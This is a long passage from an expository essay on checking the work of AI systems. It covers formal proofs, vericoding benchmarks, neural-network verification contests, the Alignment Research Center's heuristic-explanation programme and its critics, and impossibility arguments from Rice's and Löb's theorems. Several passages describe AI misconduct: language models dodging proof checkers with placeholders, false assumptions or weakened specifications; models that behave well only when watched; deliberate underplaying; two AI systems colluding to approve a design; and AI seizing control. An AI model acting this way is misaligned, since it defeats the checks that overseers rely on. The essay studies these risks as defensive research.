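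Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a version in Lean, a programming language with its own proof checker. OpenAI warned that some of the results without a Lean version could contain errors. The article also reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others.

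For the other 58 per cent, mathematicians have to rely on output-based oversight. They must read hundreds of long arguments by a system that may be better at the subject than they are. With a Lean proof, they need to read only the theorem statement and the definitions it uses, and check that these express what the manuscript claims. They still have to judge whether the result is new and whether it matters, because no proof checker does that.

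For software, Bursuc and colleagues built the largest benchmark of vericoding, their name for writing both a program and a proof from a formal specification. They collected 12,504 specifications for three languages: Dafny, Lean, and Verus, which adds proofs to the programming language Rust. For each task, a language model filled in the missing program and proof, a script looked for attempts to cheat, and the language's verifier checked the result. If verification failed, the model got the error messages and tried again, usually for up to five attempts in total. The table gives the success rates in per cent for the main set of tasks.

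| Language | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5 | 82.2 |
| Verus | 30.9 | 44.3 |
| Lean | 17.9 | 26.8 |

Tegmark and others usually quote the figures in the last column, which no single model achieved. The reported rise from 68 to 96 per cent in one year, on the easier task of proving that an existing program is correct, compares the best single model in June 2024 with the combined results of several models. The best single model in 2025 reached 89 per cent, which is still a large gain.

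Most of the tasks had solutions of under 100 lines, and the models were much better at writing the programs than at proving them correct. Bursuc and colleagues also read a random sample of the successful solutions. In about 9 per cent the specification was too weak, and in another 15 per cent it was a poor translation from another language. So in roughly a quarter of the sampled successes, the proof was valid but established something other than what the benchmark's makers had intended. Whether people can write better specifications is a separate question.

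These scores come from 2025 models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and newer models would very likely do better. The benchmark is still used, for instance as the main broad test in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026).

### Proofs about neural networks themselves

Proving something about a trained network is much harder. Researchers compare their tools for this at an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), summarises the 2025 edition, which had 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports 13 tools and 30 sets for the 2026 edition.

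Each problem consists of a network, a range of inputs, a requirement for the outputs and a time limit. The most common requirement is robustness. For an image x with the correct label c, the tool must prove that for every image x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε,

score of c on x′ > score of j on x′, for every other label j

There are far too many such images to test each one, so tools usually calculate with ranges. They start with the lowest and highest value of each input and work out, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value each unit in the network could have. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label, the proof is complete.

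The ranges are often too wide. For example, a network might have one input x between −1 and 1 and two units, a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), with output a + b. Each unit can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the calculation gives an output of at most 2. But one of the units is always zero, so the output can never be above 1. A tool can prove this by splitting the problem into two cases, since b is zero when x is between 0 and 1, and a is zero when x is between −1 and 0. The winning tool in 2026, α,β-CROWN, combines a refined version of the range calculation with splitting. But splitting on k units that could each be on or off can produce up to 2ᵏ cases, so verifying a large network can quickly exhaust the time limit.

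The table shows some of the networks in the 2026 competition. A tool gets no points for a problem it can't settle in time, so researchers are attempting networks of these sizes but may not have solved every problem.

| Network | Parameters | What a tool must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | about 4,000 | Rewordings of a sentence get the right label |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The turn advice obeys fixed rules over ranges of aircraft positions |
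| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same when any pixel changes by up to 1 step in 255 |
| Image classifier, ResNet type | 3.6 million | The label survives small changes to the picture |
| Image classifier, VGG-16 | 138 million | The label survives changes to between one pixel and all 150,528 |

The difficulty of a proof depends on the range of inputs it covers as well as on the size of the network, so a proof about one changed pixel in a huge network can be easier than a proof about a whole range of inputs to a small one. It also depends on the type of network. Transformers are the architecture behind large language models, and the team that entered the two vision transformers had cut them down to two or three layers because full-sized ones would have been too hard to verify. Both get only about 60 per cent of ordinary pictures right. Pythia-70M, the tiny language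 model in the gender experiment, has about 900 times as many weights.

Some developers train networks to make such proofs easier, but this can reduce accuracy. One network in the 2026 competition labels 85 per cent of ordinary test pictures correctly. For 60 per cent of the pictures, the winning tool could prove that the network would keep the right label under any change of up to 2 steps in 255 per pixel. For another 14 per cent, the tool had not reached an answer after 1,000 seconds. When the developers trained a network of the same design to withstand changes of 8 steps, it labelled only 58 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly.

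The sentence classifier is the closest the competition comes to language. One version deals with users who ask whether they are talking to a machine. A language model turns the sentence and several rewordings of it into lists of 30 numbers, and the tool must prove that the small classifier gives the right label to every point in a box around them. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers, so the numbers for a new rewording could fall outside the box.

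All these properties concern labels or numerical outputs over a fixed range of inputs. None of them resembles "this model will not deceive its users", which nobody has defined formally enough for a tool to prove. Tegmark and Omohundro expected verified programs to replace language models because the models' inner workings are messy, and the 2026 competition gives little reason to doubt that they are messy.

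### What can go wrong in the checker

No system can prove a falsehood, but a checker can accept one if it has what researchers call a soundness bug. Developers have found and fixed such bugs even in established proof assistants. An AI system that searches for anything the checker will accept may find a bug before it finds a proof, and a more capable system would be better at finding both.

The main protection is to keep the trusted code small. Lean lets people and AI systems use complicated tools to build a proof, but a much smaller core program checks the result, so a fault in one of the tools can't by itself make a false theorem pass. Dafny and Verus rely more heavily on large automatic solvers, so users have to trust more code. This trade-off may be worth it for ordinary software, and the vericoding scores show how much easier Dafny is for AI. For an AI system that might try to get around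 verification, a 300-line checker that people can read is probably the better choice.

Bursuc and colleagues found that language models also try to get around the checker without exploiting a bug. Lean's placeholder "sorry" lets a programmer leave a proof unfinished. In Dafny or Verus, a program can assume something false, from which anything can be proved. Models could also have changed the requirement to one that is always true. The researchers' script blocked these workarounds. The researchers also prepared for models hiding the specification inside a comment, but none tried it.

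Neural-network verifiers are harder to trust than proof checkers because they are bigger and their answers are harder to confirm. In the competition, a tool must supply a counterexample when it reports that a property fails, but it doesn't have to supply a proof when it reports that a property holds. That second kind of answer stands unless another tool finds a counterexample. The organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and give 10 for a right one, and they include problems designed to catch faulty tools. One set has 100 logic puzzles that researchers turned into networks, so the right answers are known in advance. Another contains counterexamples that ordinary search methods are unlikely to find.

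Rounding causes a further problem. Proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but networks run with a limited number of digits. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3, so a mathematically correct proof that the sum is at most 0.3 does not hold on the computer. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could find a counterexample, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers stopped allowing any tolerance on the inputs. They still accept a counterexample whose output misses by up to 0.0001, but no longer use it to penalise a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the verdict on a very close case can still depend on how the computer does the arithmetic.

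Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made vibecheck, the tool that came second in 2026, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the program and the proof but never the checker, whereas AI wrote much of vibecheck, which decides whether a proof exists. Its high place suggests that comparison with the other tools exposed few mistakes, but this is evidence from testing, which advocates of proof consider too weak for dangerous systems. An AI-written verifier would fit Tegmark and Omohundro's rule if it also had to produce a proof that a small program written by people could check.

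Even a perfect checker runs on a physical machine. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the hardware. In a well-known method, a program reads one row of a memory chip repeatedly until bits in the neighbouring rows flip. The proof was correct, but it assumed that memory keeps its contents. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware with its own proofs, which would need an accurate mathematical description of the chip and of everything an attacker could do to it.

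## Explanations checked by an algorithm instead of a reader

People could remove gender from the classifier because they could read its features. Nobody can count on being able to read the features of a more capable network, and proofs about trained networks already become impractical at sizes far below a language model's. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation led by Paul Christiano, proposes a method meant to avoid both limits. Its researchers still want to explain what happens inside a network, but the explanation doesn't have to be a proof or be understandable to a person. It may be as large as the network and just as hard to read. An algorithm takes the explanation as input and estimates how often the network will behave in some specified way.

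### Why short proofs give loose guarantees

The Center supported an experiment that shows which features of formal proof it hopes to keep and which it wants to give up. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others trained a small transformer to output the largest of k numbers, then wrote several formal proofs, each establishing a lower bound on its accuracy.

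In the Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Center, concluded that the more structure a proof used, the better its bound on a network's accuracy for a given length. A brute-force proof, which runs the network on every possible input, gives the best possible bound but is very long. If the network reads four numbers and each can take 64 values, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, inputs to check. A trivial proof takes one line but establishes only that the accuracy is at least 0 per cent. Proofs between these extremes use some knowledge of how the network finds the largest number to deal with many inputs at once.

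This tests whether someone has understood a network, because understanding should make a proof shorter without making it much weaker. But the bounds got looser as the proofs got shorter, and Hilton concluded that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable in the long run.

A short proof can greatly understate how well a network performs, because parts of the network affect each other by accident in many small ways. Suppose, with invented figures, that the proof leaves out 100 such interactions, each of which pushes the output up or down by 0.01. They could all push the same way, so the proof must allow for a total error of 1. If their directions are unrelated, the total will usually be below 0.2. The network is probably much better than the proof can show, but proving that would require examining the interactions one by one, which would make the proof long.

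### Assuming no structure until someone finds some

Hilton thinks the problem is that it is hard to prove a lack of structure. Mathematicians believe that each digit from 0 to 9 makes up a tenth of the digits of π, because they know of no reason why one digit should be more common than another, but nobody has proved it. Similarly, the outputs of certain cryptographic hash functions look random, but nobody can prove that they behave that way.

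A heuristic explanation assumes there is no hidden structure, makes the best estimate under that assumption, and revises it when someone points out structure. For example, suppose we want the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the whole numbers from 101 to 120. Before we calculate any roots, the best estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90, since the digits from 0 to 9 average 4.5. The square root of 101 is 10.049875…, so its sixth decimal digit is 5, and the estimate becomes 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. Once we have calculated all twenty digits, the estimate is exact.

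Interpretability researchers already reason like this. They have found neurons in image networks that respond to curves, and they explain a later curve neuron by its strong connections to an earlier one. A third neuron could cancel the signal, and a proof would have to rule that out, but the researchers assume no such neuron exists until somebody finds one.

Gabriel Wu, then visiting the Center, wrote a heuristic explanation for the network that finds the largest number. He approximated the error terms instead of bounding them, and his estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did. This result covers only one very small network. A heuristic explanation, unlike a valid proof, can also mislead without containing anything false. In the square-root example, someone who reported only the digits above 4.5 would push the estimate too high. The Center tries to prevent this by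 searching for structure until the estimate stops changing, but it has no proof that a given search was thorough enough.

### Measuring an explanation in bits

If nobody is going to read the explanation, something else has to determine whether it is any good. Hilton's measure is called surprise accounting, and it adds two quantities:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

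The surprise of the explanation counts how many things in it had to be exactly as they are for no apparent reason. The remaining surprise measures how improbable the observed behaviour is given the explanation. These correspond to the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound, but both are in bits, so they can be added. One bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing on a particular side.

Hilton's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The inputs feed a top half and a bottom half, each with seven AND or OR gates arranged like a knockout tournament, and one last gate combines the two results. The circuit looks random, but it seems to output TRUE whatever the inputs are.

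Eight Boolean inputs have 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Without an explanation, each combination could as easily have given FALSE as TRUE, so the surprise is 256 bits. A brute-force proof would also check 256 cases.

The simplest thing to notice is that the last gate is an OR. On random inputs an OR gate outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so each of the 256 results is less surprising than a coin toss. Noticing the OR costs 1 bit, because the gate could have been an AND:

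1 + 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 107.25 bits

The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Each input to a gate in the top half has a partner in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one of the two partners always has a NOT. In every later layer, either both have one or neither does. So partners in the first layer are always opposite, a correlation of −1. The outputs of two partnered gates stay opposite if the gates are of different types, but the opposition disappears if they are of the same type. If the types are random, the correlation halves at each layer, from −1 to −0.5, −0.25 and −0.125 at the last gate. An OR outputs FALSE only when both its inputs are false, and the negative correlation makes this slightly less likely, so the chance of TRUE rises to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125.

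There are fifteen pairs of inputs, counting the pair that enters the last gate, so the pattern costs 15 bits on top of the 1 bit for the OR:

16 + 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 107.17 bits

This is hardly an improvement. The explanation is 15 bits more expensive and saves just over 15.

In the last pattern, the bottom half has an OR wherever the top half has an AND, and vice versa. Together with the NOT gates, this makes the bottom half the negation of the top half, because "not (a and b)" means the same as "(not a) or (not b)". A statement or its negation is always true. The seven pairs of gates add 7 bits, and no surprise remains.

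| What one has noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Hilton knew that a better explanation almost certainly couldn't bring the total below 23, because he had built the circuit by choosing the top half at random, copying it in negated form and joining the halves with an OR. Someone who chose the bottom half and the last gate at random would have the same chance of getting this match as of guessing 23 coin tosses correctly. In general, when the total surprise of an explanation equals the amount of selection that went into producing the behaviour, there is no reason to look for a better one.

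Surprise accounting also determines when a lookup table is a good explanation. If a network has memorised unrelated facts, a list of them may be the best explanation, but if it has learned a rule, an explanation that uses the rule will have a lower total surprise than a list.

The final explanation of the circuit is a proof and the one before it is not, but the same measure applies to both. For a real network, the Center hopes to start from a generic explanation with many adjustable numbers and use an optimiser to lower the total surprise, much as training lowers a network's error. Nobody builds a trained network by hand, so nobody can tell the researchers how much surprise to expect, but they can estimate it from the training process.

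### Competing with sampling

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center adopted a more concrete goal, set out in *Competing with sampling*. Suppose developers have a catastrophe detector, perhaps a group of AI models that investigate an output at length and mark it 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The developers could search for the inputs most likely to cause catastrophes and train the model to avoid those catastrophes. This requires an estimate of how often the detector would output 1. The usual method is to run the model on random inputs and count, but if catastrophes are very rare, the count will be zero whatever the exact rate.

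Knowing the detector's structure can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate how often it outputs 1. Suppose it does so only when three conditions all hold, and an explanation shows that they are independent. If each holds once in a million inputs, all three hold together once in 10¹⁸ inputs. Sampling alone would take about 10¹⁸ runs to see this happen, but with the explanation, about three million runs are enough to estimate the three rates.

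The Center's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that some method based on structure can always do at least as well as random sampling. For any network with weights θ there should be an explanation π, not much longer than θ itself, that an estimator G can use to answer questions about the network. Let c be a randomly chosen context for the network, x a random input, μ(c) the network's true average output over x, and v(c) the variance of its outputs. The principle requires that

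average over c of (G(θ, π, c, ε) − μ(c))² ≤ ε² × average over c of v(c)

and that G take no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network 1/ε² times. With ε = 0.01, this is 10,000 runs, and the right-hand side is the error that 10,000 random samples would give on average. The contexts are there to prevent a cheat. If there were only one question, π could simply contain the answer, but an explanation of limited length can't list the answers to a huge number of them.

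G must also be "mechanistic", which the Center hasn't defined precisely. Its rule of thumb is that the method must never assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, the default estimate of its average output is 0, and it outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs that G checks. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. G may count only what it has checked, so without an explanation it must answer 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001. The researchers believe that if the network outputs 1 on every input, a short explanation of this exists, but G can't use the fact until it has the explanation.

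This rule seems odd as statistics, since the sampler would be right far more often. It is meant to guard against deception, because if a model behaves well whenever someone is looking, the cases checked are misleading about the rest. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Mike Winer, also at the Center, extends the rule to the model's parts, so that a correlation between two neurons on 100 inputs is no evidence about other inputs either. He describes the aim as breaking a frightening object into pieces that can't conspire against the person examining it. Looking at one neuron at a time doesn't achieve this, because any deception would be in how the neurons interact.

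### What works for random networks

The best result so far concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks that alternate between multiplying a list of numbers by weights and applying a simple function to each result, such as max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of MLPs with random weights over random inputs drawn from a bell curve.

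The average output of a single unit can be calculated without running any inputs through it. If x₁ and x₂ are independent draws from the standard bell curve and the unit computes z = 3x₁ + 4x₂, then z also follows a bell curve, with standard deviation √(9 + 16) = 5. The unit outputs max(0, z), which has an average of 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. The next layer is harder because max(0, z) doesn't follow a bell curve and units that share inputs are correlated. Wu and colleagues therefore summarize each layer by its cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order cumulants are covariances, and higher orders measure how far the distribution is from a bell curve. The algorithm calculates each layer's cumulants, up to some order K, from those of the layer before.

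For a fixed number of layers, the best version of the algorithm provably matches the accuracy of sampling with n times fewer calculations, where n is the width of the network. The proof assumes certain simple functions between layers and applies only when the target accuracy is reasonably high. In experiments with networks 256 units wide, the algorithm's squared error was around 1,000 times smaller than sampling's for the same number of arithmetic operations with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. Counting operations also makes the algorithm look more efficient than it currently is in practice, because its implementation spends most of its running time on extra steps that add little to the count.

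The rare-event results matter most for safety. The researchers turned the output into a yes-or-no event and gave both methods a budget of about 5,700 samples. Sampling becomes worse than guessing a probability of zero once the event is rarer than one in 5,700. The algorithm's error stayed under 30 per cent for events a hundred times rarer, about one in 570,000.

Wu and colleagues could measure these errors because they had also run about 17 billion samples to get the right answers. Sampling can't provide the answers for the events the Alignment Research Center ultimately cares about, so people would have to trust the estimator because it had worked on cases where sampling could check it. The tests also used networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything and so have no aims to hide. When the researchers used the estimates to train a small network to copy another, the method was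 slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because their guarantees cover only random networks, not partly trained ones. In 2026 the Center opened a public contest to improve the estimators, also for random networks.

### Why the Center wants to watch training

A neural network's finished weights may not be enough to work out what it is really doing. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way of scrambling a program so that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond what its inputs and outputs reveal. A neural network is a program, so if its weights were scrambled this way, no efficient analysis of them could reveal what it was really doing.

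The Alignment Research Center proposes building the explanation during training, when the structure first appears. In the version of the matching sampling principle that it calls "train and explain", a second algorithm runs alongside the training algorithm and adds to the explanation whenever training adds something to the weights. The Center conjectures that this need take no longer than training, up to a constant factor. If it took the same time, the cost of training would double, which the Center considers a small expense for avoiding catastrophe. Winer believes any tool that has to withstand a model working against it must monitor training in this way.

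The argument concerns the worst case. People obfuscate programs deliberately, and the cryptographic result doesn't imply that ordinary training produces scrambled weights. But a capable model trying to hide its reasoning, or a developer with something to hide, might come closer to the worst case than ordinary training does.

Watching training also makes the method much harder to adopt, because researchers would have to be involved from the start. A company might stop training models from scratch and only adapt one it had finished years earlier. The Center's researchers discussed this case, and a former colleague thinks they would accept that it could make the plan fail unless the company agreed to train a new model.

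### What the Center has not worked out

The plan needs a way to identify structure in a trained network and turn it into advice for the estimator. Winer writes that there isn't a single non-trivial problem of this type that the Center fully understands. The Center currently guesses that the advice should be short programs that could have produced the network. He thinks good examples on simple systems would be a huge success and that continued failure would be a serious warning sign.

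Christiano (2026) also admits, in *Returning to ARC*, that the Center can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard. He says that doing so for AlgZoo, its collection of tiny networks trained on algorithmic tasks, would be a huge milestone. One commenter claimed to have calculated the accuracy of several AlgZoo networks exactly from their weights, but kept the code private, so readers couldn't check the claim.

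Mechanistic anomaly detection is in a worse state. The method would find an explanation for a model's good performance in training, then use only that explanation to predict its performance on a new input. If the model appears to do well but the explanation predicts that it should do badly, then it is succeeding for some other reason, and the method raises an alarm. In the vault example, the cameras would show the contents as safe, but not because the contents were there. A working version would help with both deception and reward hacking. But Winer writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, that he can't begin to say how the method would work, and that it has mostly been set aside for now.

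The plan also needs a training target, a mathematically defined function that scores a model's outputs or the resulting states of the world. Winer calls this the most neglected part of the Center's work, and people disagree about whether human goals can be stated formally at all.

Even a complete explanation would not reveal a model's goals. Christiano's example is a chess program that sometimes plays badly on purpose. The estimator would never report that the program was doing this, but if asked for the program's chance of winning, it would give a lower estimate in those games. Similarly, a person could ask how likely an investigation would be to find something horribly wrong, and the estimate should jump when a model starts to seize control. The person has to think of the question but doesn't need to follow the calculation or play chess better than the program. As it stands, this method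 can't detect a model that could seize control in a way no investigation would uncover.

### Facts that have no explanation

The most detailed criticism comes from David Matolcsi, who worked at the Center from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of its plans. His main objection, in Matolcsi (2025), *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, is about facts a network learns from data. GPT-2, an early language model, continues "Barack" with "Obama". The reasons for that lie in American politics and can't be found inside the network, so an explanation has to include it as a brute fact. But if brute facts are allowed, it is unclear what stops an explanation from also including "the model behaves nicely whenever the prompt asks it to", which would leave unexamined the behaviour it was meant to examine.

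Explaining too much is also a danger. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity explains both. A procedure that looks for the best possible explanation might use up its compute rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model never learned, before it found anything relevant to deception. Matolcsi saw no workable plan for directing the effort to the right places.

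A long 2026 reply to Matolcsi, apparently by Christiano, changes the position Matolcsi was attacking. The Center now holds that everything in a purely computational system has an explanation, and that brute facts come only from data about the world. For example, it should be possible to predict more accurately than by playing out many games how much losing its queen reduces a chess program's chance of winning. The method should prefer simple brute facts. A model needs only a tiny part of its weights to store the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack", but "the model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so no sensible learning procedure would adopt it as a basic fact. The Center has also dropped the idea of dividing effort between questions. It now wants one explanation about as long as the network, and leaves unstructured details to the estimator's computing time.

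This is a substantive answer because it rules out calling every failure a brute fact, but it is still only an argument. The reply concedes that the new position makes the whole plan look much more ambitious, and that the Center has given less attention to learning facts about the outside world than to its other problems. It proposes testing that part once the researchers can explain networks in purely computational settings, which they can't do yet.

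The reply agrees with another of Matolcsi's points, that people explain a lot by referring to the goals of others. For example, food appears on a shop's shelves because the employees are competent and it is their job to put it there. If an AI system builds a second system to guard a vault, the explanation "a capable system is trying to make the cameras show the contents" fits honest guarding and tampering equally well. The Center offers no guarantee that the systems an aligned AI builds will also be aligned.

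Christiano says this approach depends on two claims. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always found one eventually. Matolcsi is less sure. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect the Hadamard conjecture, about the existence of certain grids of plus and minus ones, to be true, but he and his colleagues couldn't find a simple argument for it. Christiano's second claim is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, so if training can produce a network, a similar process can explain it. He gives this a less than 50% chance of being true.

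Matolcsi gives the full plan about a zero chance of success and says that his colleagues usually gave it 10 to 20 per cent. Christiano now gives it about a 10 per cent chance of succeeding before AI systems make the Center's own researchers obsolete. He still thinks it is worth pursuing because he sees a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing safety methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and he considers the Center's approach the most promising backup. If the approach is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that the Center will find out within 6 to 12 months.

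## The case that the dependence on the evaluator cannot be escaped

Even if the Alignment Research Center's plan worked, a person would still have to think of the right question to ask about a model. Sceptics argue that every method of oversight leaves people with a judgement like this, about as hard as the one the method replaces.

Suppose an AI system writes new control software for a national power grid, and no engineer can tell whether the software is any good. An interpretability team examines the system and reports that it was trying to balance the load and that nothing in its activations looks like sabotage. Someone then has to judge whether the report leaves out anything important. If the engineers give that job to a second AI system, they have to decide whether to trust it. The first system could instead supply a proof that voltages stay within fixed limits. A proof checker can confirm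 the proof, but the engineers still have to judge whether a grid needs anything beyond those limits and whether the mathematical description of the grid is accurate. Engineers who could judge both might have been able to evaluate the software without the proof.

Some judgement always remains, but this doesn't prove much. Someone who checks Cole's factors has to trust their own multiplication, and nobody objects to that. The sceptics need to show that the judgement gets no easier when it moves from an output to an explanation or a specification. In the gender experiment it did get easier, since anyone can see that female pronouns are irrelevant to nursing. With the grid it could go either way, because an engineer who can't follow a million lines of code may know exactly which voltages destroy a transformer but still not think of a fault that spreads from a neighbouring country. Some sceptics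 argue that the judgement stays hard for the tasks that matter most. Others have looked for theorems that would settle the question for every task.

### Plans that people can't check

*AGI Ruin* (2022), by Machine Intelligence Research Institute co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, lists reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI with abilities as broad as a person's and at least as good, to kill everyone. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody knows what happens inside large networks. He added that even if people could interpret the numbers, the contents would probably be alien, because the networks don't think in human concepts. Researchers can now partly test that claim.

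He also doubted that a good detector would be enough. Like Amodei, he warned against training a model on what the detector finds. If developers found out that a moderately capable system was planning to kill people, they still wouldn't know how to build a more capable one that wasn't planning to.

Yudkowsky's argument about outputs starts from the reason for using such a system, which is that it finds options people wouldn't have found. The effects of its plan depend on a world that people only partly understand. He reasoned that if people could foresee everything the plan would do, the system would be weaker than they are in that area. He compared the situation to showing someone in the thirteenth century the full design of an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on laws of physics they don't know.

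This reasoning moves too quickly from checking a plan to foreseeing everything it will do. The evaluator of the warehouse robot doesn't need to know why the network chose a route, only that the route stays clear of people. But Yudkowsky had much larger tasks in mind. He thought the first developers of AGI would have to use it for something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AGI, and he claimed that no output people could check would be enough. He offered no proof, and argued only that nobody had named such an output and that there was no reason one should exist.

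He also did not expect a second AI system to be a reliable checker. In his example, one system designs nanomachines and has a hidden goal of filling the universe with staples. The system that checks the design has a hidden goal of making paperclips. If both can reason well enough about each other's code, the designer can commit to sharing the universe with the checker in return for its approval.

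However, Yudkowsky introduced the list with the words "None of this is about anything being impossible in principle". He thought that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months. He claims that people won't find the methods in time, when the first serious failure could be the last. His list therefore doesn't support the view that oversight of more capable systems is impossible in principle.

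### Rice's theorem

Most of the theorems that sceptics cite go back to Alan Turing's proof that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to every property that depends only on a program's outputs for each input and that some programs have and others lack. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

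The proof turns a checker for the property into a solution to Turing's problem. Suppose there is a perfect checker for some property, and suppose that a program that runs forever on every input lacks it. (If such a program has the property, the same argument works with the answers reversed.) Choose a program q that has the property. To find out whether some program M stops on an input w, build a new program M′ that does the following with any input y:

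1. Run M on w and ignore the result.
2. Output q(y).

If M stops on w, M′ gives the same outputs as q and has the property. If M never stops, M′ never reaches the second step and lacks the property. We could therefore use the checker's answer about M′ to decide whether M stops on w, but Turing showed that no algorithm can always decide this.

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied the same idea to harm. Their program runs a machine M on an input w and then runs a procedure that harms people, so it causes harm exactly when M stops. A perfect test for harm would again solve Turing's halting problem. They assumed that a superintelligent machine could run any program, and they counted it as containable only if a control strategy stopped it whenever it would harm people and otherwise let it act.

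The theorem rules out a checker that never approves a harmful program and never rejects a harmless one. A checker that never approves a harmful program is still possible if it also rejects many harmless ones. For example, it could reject every program that contains the harmful procedure, including those that would never run it. Real harm doesn't come with a labelled procedure, so a useful checker would need something more like a proof, but it could still err on the side of rejection.

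*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, argues that designers don't have to predict arbitrary programs. They study particular programs, which they can write in a way that makes them easier to verify. Similarly, no method can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Designers could also build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

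Alfonseca and colleagues considered restricted programs and rejected them. They wrote that formal verification works only for narrow classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains, whereas a superintelligence would use a programming language that can express any program and would take the state of the world as its input. They thought this was unavoidable if people wanted help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. But programmers have written verified operating-system kernels in languages that can express any program, so verification depends on whether somebody can prove the property for the particular program they wrote.

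One of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples of a generally unsolvable problem has since been settled in particular cases. A busy beaver is a very simple machine that does as much as possible before it stops, and no algorithm can identify busy beavers in general. Alfonseca and colleagues noted that nobody had proved whether about 40 small machines run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the question for every five-state machine and checked the proof with the proof assistant Coq. The machines that stop do so within 47,176,870 steps.

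CSER's reply has limits too. CSER accepted that complex programs could be unpredictable in practice and have unintended consequences. AI agents also write and run new programs all the time, so a ban on arbitrary programs would be a real restriction on what they can do.

### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Even if designers proved that one system was safe, letting it use proofs to approve its own improvements would be difficult because it would have to trust a reasoner like itself.

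Let T be a formal system, such as the axioms of ordinary mathematics, and let □P mean "T has a proof of P". To trust T about P is to accept □P → P, which means that if T has a proof of P, then P is true. This seems harmless, but Löb's theorem, which holds for any T that includes basic arithmetic, severely limits when T itself can prove it:

if T proves □P → P, then T proves P

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □P → P, and add "P is false" to T as an axiom. The enlarged system can prove that T has no proof of P. But if T has no proof of P, adding "P is false" can't cause a contradiction, so the enlarged system can also prove its own consistency. By Gödel's result, it must be inconsistent. Therefore "P is false" contradicts T, and T proves P.

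*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies what Löb's theorem means for an agent that builds similar agents. Suppose the agent acts only when it can prove in the formal system T that an action is safe, and it is considering a successor that follows the same rule. The agent knows that the successor will have a proof of safety for everything it does. To conclude that the successor's actions will be safe, the agent has to get from "T proves that this action is safe" to "this action is safe". By Löb's theorem, T allows that step only for actions that T can already prove safe, so the agent would have to check the actions one by one. That would defeat the purpose of building a more capable successor, which is to find actions the agent couldn't find.

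People can trust a system without predicting each of its actions. According to the Alignment Forum's page on *Vingean reflection*, the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue couldn't predict its moves, but they understood how it searched and had good reason to believe it was trying to win. In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares looked for a way to make such reasoning reliable when an agent builds a successor far more intelligent than itself.

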